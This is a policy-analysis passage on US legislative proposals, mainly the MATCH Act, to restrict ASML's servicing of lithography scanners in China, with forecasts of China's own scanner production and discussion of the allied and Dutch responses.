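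Neither analysis is very informative about immersion scanners. Reinsch and colleagues studied deposition, etching, process control and testing, where fabs could turn to Chinese or other foreign suppliers. They accept that controls can work on technology China cannot buy elsewhere or develop quickly, such as EUV. Immersion DUV nearly fit that description in 2024, and still does if Japan and the Netherlands both join a ban.

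Allen's evidence that Beijing was already determined supports CNAS, but it has a different weakness. The fabs, rather than the government, operate the scanners, and for lithography they have mostly kept buying from ASML. Their willingness to use Chinese scanners could therefore grow much more than the government's determination.

A ban could speed up China's toolmakers while still holding back its chip production. CSET says that US and allied controls have accelerated China's push for its own equipment. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says that such controls have significantly set back China's production of AI chips.

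### Where China's own scanners stand

In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion scanners. The company planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with the first going to SMIC, CXMT and the chipmaker Hua Hong, according to *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (Liu, 2026). Reuters then named the company as Aishengna, citing one unnamed source. Aishengna was founded in August 2023 and appears to have taken on engineers from China's two main scanner developers, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) and the Huawei-linked Yuliangsheng.

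"Mass production" is an overstatement for five machines, when ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion scanners this year. The machines also have to work in commercial production after delivery, and Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told Liu that it is very difficult to keep machines this complex running around the clock for a whole year. SMIC has been testing a Yuliangsheng scanner since September 2025, and in late October 2026 Chiu still described China's immersion scanners as not ready for production.

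Forecasts of what comes next differ by up to a decade, partly because they are about different milestones:

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| UBS, an investment bank | High-volume production of immersion scanners | 2028–2031 |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis | DUV scanners made entirely in China | By 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | Large-scale commercial use of scanners that can make 7 nm chips | 2032–2038, most likely around 2035 |

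The AI Futures Project bases its dates on ASML's history. One method counts the 30 years from the first DUV research tool in 1988 to TSMC's commercial production of 7 nm chips with immersion DUV in 2018. Adding those years to 2002, when SMEE began, gives 2032. If the count starts with ASML's first DUV tool in 1991, the interval is 27 years, and adding it to the date of SMEE's first DUV tool, 2011, gives 2038. The other method treats Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype as roughly equal to ASML's machines of 2007. ASML produced a scanner capable of 7 nm eight years after 2007, and TSMC started commercial production 11 years after 2007, which gives a range of 2033 to 2036.

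UBS rates China's current level lower, comparing it to ASML's in about 2004, according to TrendForce. By the second method, that would put 7 nm production between 2037 and 2040. UBS's much earlier dates make sense only if it is counting scanners for less demanding chips, or if it expects China to move much faster than ASML did.

China might well move faster because it knows which designs worked, has generous state funding, and can use AI for software and simulation. The AI Futures Project considers the effect of this AI use a large source of uncertainty. But China's suppliers are weaker and its fabs are less experienced. A forecast based on one company's history cannot show the net effect of these factors, or how many years a servicing ban would add or remove.

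If Aishengna meets its targets, it will have built about 25 scanners by the end of 2027. If a ban shrank China's existing fleet by 10% a year, China would lose about 34 scanners in the first year. Chinese production could not offset even that slow decline until 2028 at the earliest. The first Chinese machines are also unlikely to be precise enough for the critical layers of a 7 nm chip, but each one used on simpler layers could free an ASML scanner for more demanding work.

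## Which kind of ban do analysts propose, and would allies follow?

The share of China's chipmaking tools that a ban would affect depends on how governments define its targets. They could ban servicing at particular fabs, at all of a named company's fabs, or for every customer in China. They could also let servicing continue under licence, an option that negotiators in Congress reportedly chose in early December 2026.

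### Individual fabs

A fab-specific control applies to factories that make advanced chips. It does the least damage to ordinary chip production, because ASML can keep servicing scanners that print chips for cars. Much of current US policy works this way, and in October 2024 SemiAnalysis described how Chinese companies get around it.

The clearest case is a pair of SMIC fabs joined by a bridge, where an automated overhead track can carry wafers between them. The US had blacklisted one fab, which worked on advanced chips, but the other could still import many advanced tools because it officially ran only older processes. A wafer could therefore cross the bridge, go through a tool the blacklisted fab was not allowed to buy, and come back. SemiAnalysis inferred this from the layout and did not observe it, but a supplier would find it very hard to rule out.

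The US rule of December 2024 covers connected buildings but not neighbouring ones. SemiAnalysis used satellite photos to show that Pengjin, which was not on the blacklist, was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, a blacklisted maker of advanced logic chips. It also noted that a fab can have tools delivered to a warehouse and move them later.

A servicing rule is somewhat easier to check than a sales rule because engineers who visit a scanner can see which building it is in. But they can't see where all its wafers go, and a fab can change what it makes after they leave. SemiAnalysis therefore wants repeated inspections instead of a single check at installation.

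The South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix also run fabs in China, and a fab-specific rule could cover those fabs if their chips count as advanced. Existing US rules address this through case-by-case licence reviews for allied-owned plants.

### Whole companies

A company-wide control removes the need to know what each building makes. Sponsors of the MATCH Act say they want to stop five Chinese chipmakers from buying equipment for older fabs and later moving it to advanced ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*. The five are SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC.

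The drawback of banning service to listed companies is that their ordinary production suffers along with their advanced chips. SMIC's older fabs would lose support, while a Chinese competitor not on the list could keep its service contracts and perhaps take some of SMIC's customers.

To check compliance, a supplier has to know who controls a fab, which is simpler than knowing how the fab uses its tools. But owners can hide their control by setting up new companies, and SemiAnalysis argues that they can do this faster than regulators can list the companies. It recommends updating the US blacklist every month and checking which unlisted fabs are next to listed ones.

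The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), as introduced on 2 April, covers fabs more broadly. It includes any fab that one of the five companies has ever owned or controlled, or that makes chips at its direction. It also includes the fabs of companies that have a joint venture or a research or technology agreement with any of the five, or with any Chinese toolmaker.

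That last clause could cause trouble for Samsung and SK Hynix. The bill exempts existing advanced fabs in China that remain foreign-owned, but the exemption does not apply to the clause on partners. Read literally, the clause could bring a Korean company's Chinese fabs under the ban if the company has even one joint development agreement with a Chinese toolmaker.

### The whole country

A countrywide control applies to a type of machine anywhere in China. In their AEI report, Fedasiuk and Torres propose such a control on servicing. They would set technical thresholds for measures such as aperture, overlay and wavelength, and cut off servicing for any scanner above them, whoever operates it. Regulators would no longer have to establish what the owner intends to do with the machine.

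The two authors say their thresholds would not cover every DUV machine. The thresholds would still cover most of the immersion fleet, because the NXT:1980i can make 7 nm chips. Many of these scanners print memory or older chips, so a countrywide rule would affect far more ordinary production than the other bans. The AEI proposal has no exemption for Samsung or SK Hynix. The MATCH Act exempts existing foreign-owned fabs from its countrywide controls, but its wording excludes "exports" to those fabs without mentioning servicing. The Commerce Department would probably have to decide whether the exemption covers servicing too.

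Chinese companies could still turn to independent repairers and bring in parts through third countries. Fedasiuk and Torres accept that buyers could acquire restricted machines in pieces, and want controls on vital components to follow. SemiAnalysis thinks fewer than 100 critical components, each from specific suppliers, would need restricting.

ASML's compliance would be easy to check, because almost any visit or shipment to a Chinese-owned immersion scanner would be a violation. Tracking what happened to the machines afterwards would be harder. Advanced tools send operating data back to their makers, and SemiAnalysis lists losing that data as a drawback of a strict cut-off. However, it doubts the data is worth much to governments, because Chinese law already restricts sharing it.

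### A licence instead of a ban

Under a licence requirement, ASML would need government approval before servicing a machine. The requirement can be combined with any of the three scopes above. Its effect depends on how officials judge the applications. If they start from a presumption of denial, as US officials do for American toolmakers' work at advanced Chinese-owned fabs, the result is close to a ban. If they decide case by case, they could approve routine repairs at a fab that makes older chips and refuse work that improves a scanner's overlay.

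Governments could also learn more from licensing than from a ban. Each application could include the machine's location, its fault and the parts it needs, and officials might be able to tell from a series of applications for one scanner that its owner had moved it. A fab could still lie about what it makes, so officials would need a way to check its claims.

For ordinary chipmakers, and for Samsung and SK Hynix if they lost their exemption, the main problems would be delay and uncertainty. They can't wait months for a decision when a scanner breaks down, so a slow licensing office could do much of the damage of a ban even if it never refused a license.

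### How the MATCH Act changed

The MATCH Act combines these designs: it would put countrywide controls on tools that China cannot make well enough or in sufficient numbers, and wider restrictions on particular fabs and companies. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), introduced on 13 April, closely follows the House bill. Both bills give allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls and define servicing broadly enough to include remote diagnosis, training and maintenance advice.

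The House sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, offered a softer text later that month, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). The versions compare as follows:

| Version | Servicing at covered fabs | Time for allies | Chipmakers covered at all their fabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, April | Licence, with a policy of denial | 150 days, plus up to 90 | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong |
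| Senate bill, April | Licence, with a policy of denial | 150 days, plus up to 90 | The same five |
| House substitute, April | Licence | 240 days, plus up to 60 | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC |
| Deal reported in December | Licence | 150 days | Not reported |

The substitute is unclear about how officials should judge servicing applications. It sets a presumption of denial for exports but requires only a licence for servicing. However, a later clause requires officials to certify that they review servicing applications "under the same standard". This could mean the same standard as for exports, which would make the licence requirement almost a ban, or only that the US and its allies must apply the same test to each other's companies.

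Spare parts are an even bigger complication because the substitute's definition of servicing includes repair and calibration but does not mention parts, which fall under the export rules. If an ally missed the deadline, the US would prohibit exports from that country to covered fabs of nearly any item with American content or technology. An ASML engineer might then get a licence to repair a scanner but be unable to bring the replacement sensor. The substitute, though softer, would therefore restrict repairs that need new parts much more than it appears to.

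In June, Baumgartner proposed adding the measure to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) kept the licence requirement and the 240 days. It also let officials keep their certifications and reports to Congress confidential, which would make it harder for outsiders to see whether allies had complied. By mid-July the MATCH Act was one of three China-related export measures moving into the defence bill, according to Chow's (2026) *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* in the South China Morning Post.

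The bill's prospects improved in November after a scandal involving the chip designer Nvidia strengthened support for controls on China. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a growing consensus on limiting chip exports, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cited Politico.

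The next day, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, on the technology news site Paktechstan, that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed. They had replaced the outright servicing ban with a requirement for US permission, and allies would have 150 days to align their controls. Citing Bloomberg, Faisal wrote that leaders were expected to release the defence package as soon as that week, so Congress had not yet passed it.

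If this account is right, the deal combines the House substitute's approach to servicing with the original bills' shorter deadline. The licence requirement had already been in the House text since April. If the president signs the bill at the end of December, the 150 days would run out at the end of May 2027. The extension in the original bills would give Chinese fabs up to three more months to stockpile parts.

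### How Washington could bind ASML

American toolmakers have an interest in allies adopting the same restrictions. SemiAnalysis gives the example of cryogenic etching tools for advanced memory, which only Lam Research and Tokyo Electron can make. If Washington restricts only Lam, Chinese fabs will buy the tools from Tokyo Electron instead.

Fedasiuk and Torres would begin with diplomacy and use the Foreign Direct Product Rule only as a last resort. The MATCH Act follows the same order but sets a deadline. If allies cannot show progress by then, the Commerce Department must act alone and apply the rule, according to *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from the Office of Rep. Goodlander.

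The US lacks jurisdiction over a Dutch engineer's labour, so the bills control work on the machine instead. They cover any item that the US has brought, or could bring, under its export rules, including a foreign machine with any American content. ASML's scanners easily meet that test, and the company's need for American parts also gives the US practical leverage. Fedasiuk and Torres suggest restricting the use of American components and software in servicing if diplomacy fails.

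Chiu argues that existing US rules offer a response. The House substitute names one such rule, General Prohibition 10, which bars anyone from servicing an item under US jurisdiction if they know it was exported, or is about to be, in violation of the rules. The substitute says Commerce could clarify how this applies to chipmaking tools. The prohibition would be most useful against smuggled or illegally diverted machines. But most of ASML's scanners reached China legally, so for those, officials would first have to show a later violation, such as an unlicensed transfer to an advanced fab.

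Using existing powers would be faster than waiting for Congress, but the executive branch has had those powers for years without stopping ASML's servicing. The sponsors want to remove its discretion, as the title of Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* suggests, but a licence requirement gives much of it back. Reiners (2026) expects the White House to have discretion over how strictly it applies the act, in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis. President Trump might decline to enforce the toughest provisions to protect relations with Beijing, and a later president could reverse that.

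In 2024, SemiAnalysis proposed a similar extension of US jurisdiction, which would cut the permitted share of American content to zero for sales and services to restricted companies. It predicted that existing Chinese fabs would be "severely handicapped if not inoperable within six months". The forecast is for entire fabs losing new tools and support at the same time, and SemiAnalysis gives no data for it. SMIC kept producing chips after American toolmakers withdrew, which is a reason to doubt the forecast.

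The same analysis warns that the policy would offend allies and encourage toolmakers to design American technology out of their machines. SemiAnalysis considers removing that technology effectively impossible even in the medium term. Tools often run on Windows, for example, and replacing it would mean rebuilding much of their software. ASML might still start with the parts that are easiest to replace, which would slowly reduce Washington's leverage over the company.

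### Would allies follow?

The Dutch government opposes the bill. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "disproportionate and unacceptable" in late November and said he would raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami, according to *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026). Reiners writes that European diplomats and the Dutch royal family had already lobbied against it. The objection is partly about sovereignty, because the US would decide whether a Dutch company may repair a Dutch machine it sold legally.

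Money also affects whether allies would follow. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year, and the bill could put up to $9 billion of sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). That figure covers lost sales as well as lost servicing, so a servicing ban alone would cost less. ASML also depends less on China than it did in 2024, when the country provided nearly $12 billion, more than a third of its revenue.

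SemiAnalysis replies that toolmakers exaggerate such losses. American toolmakers had some of their best results in the two years after the October 2022 controls, and Lam recovered within a year of losing its largest customer. But SemiAnalysis also attributes their wider profit margins in that period mainly to China. Their success shows that companies can prosper under controls that still allow large sales to China, but it is weak evidence of how they would fare under a near-total cut-off. ASML can sell a new scanner to a customer elsewhere, but if it stops servicing a machine already in China, it loses that income.

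The risk of retaliation is harder to estimate. Beijing condemned the chip measures in July as a threat to global supply chains. Reiners notes that China's 2025 export controls on rare earths, a response to US trade actions, also affected European companies. He thinks Beijing would probably punish the Netherlands to discourage other countries from siding with Washington. The Dutch would then suffer much of the harm from an American decision.

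Fedasiuk and Torres also expect retaliation and deep friction with The Hague, but think China's progress in AI chips would do more harm. SemiAnalysis says an AI-capable China would harm the allies' own security interests. European governments may not be persuaded. Reiners points out that they do not share Washington's interest in holding back Chinese AI, and that Europe benefits when Chinese companies compete with American AI labs. He warns that coercion would strengthen anti-American and pro-Chinese politicians just as Europe is hardening its own policy towards China.

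Judging by its past behaviour, the Netherlands might go further than Jetten's words suggest. After the US extended its controls to two of ASML's mid-range scanners in 2023, the Dutch government took over the licensing of both within a year. It already requires licences for parts and software for restricted scanners, so requiring them for engineers' visits too would be a smaller step than a ban.

The MATCH Act offers a similar exchange, because Commerce may lift US controls on an ally's products once the ally adopts equivalent ones. Under the House substitute, US officials must reimpose the American controls within 60 days if they find that an ally has materially weakened its own, including through the way it handles licences. This provision covers a approach the Dutch might hope to take, which is to adopt a licence requirement and then approve most applications.
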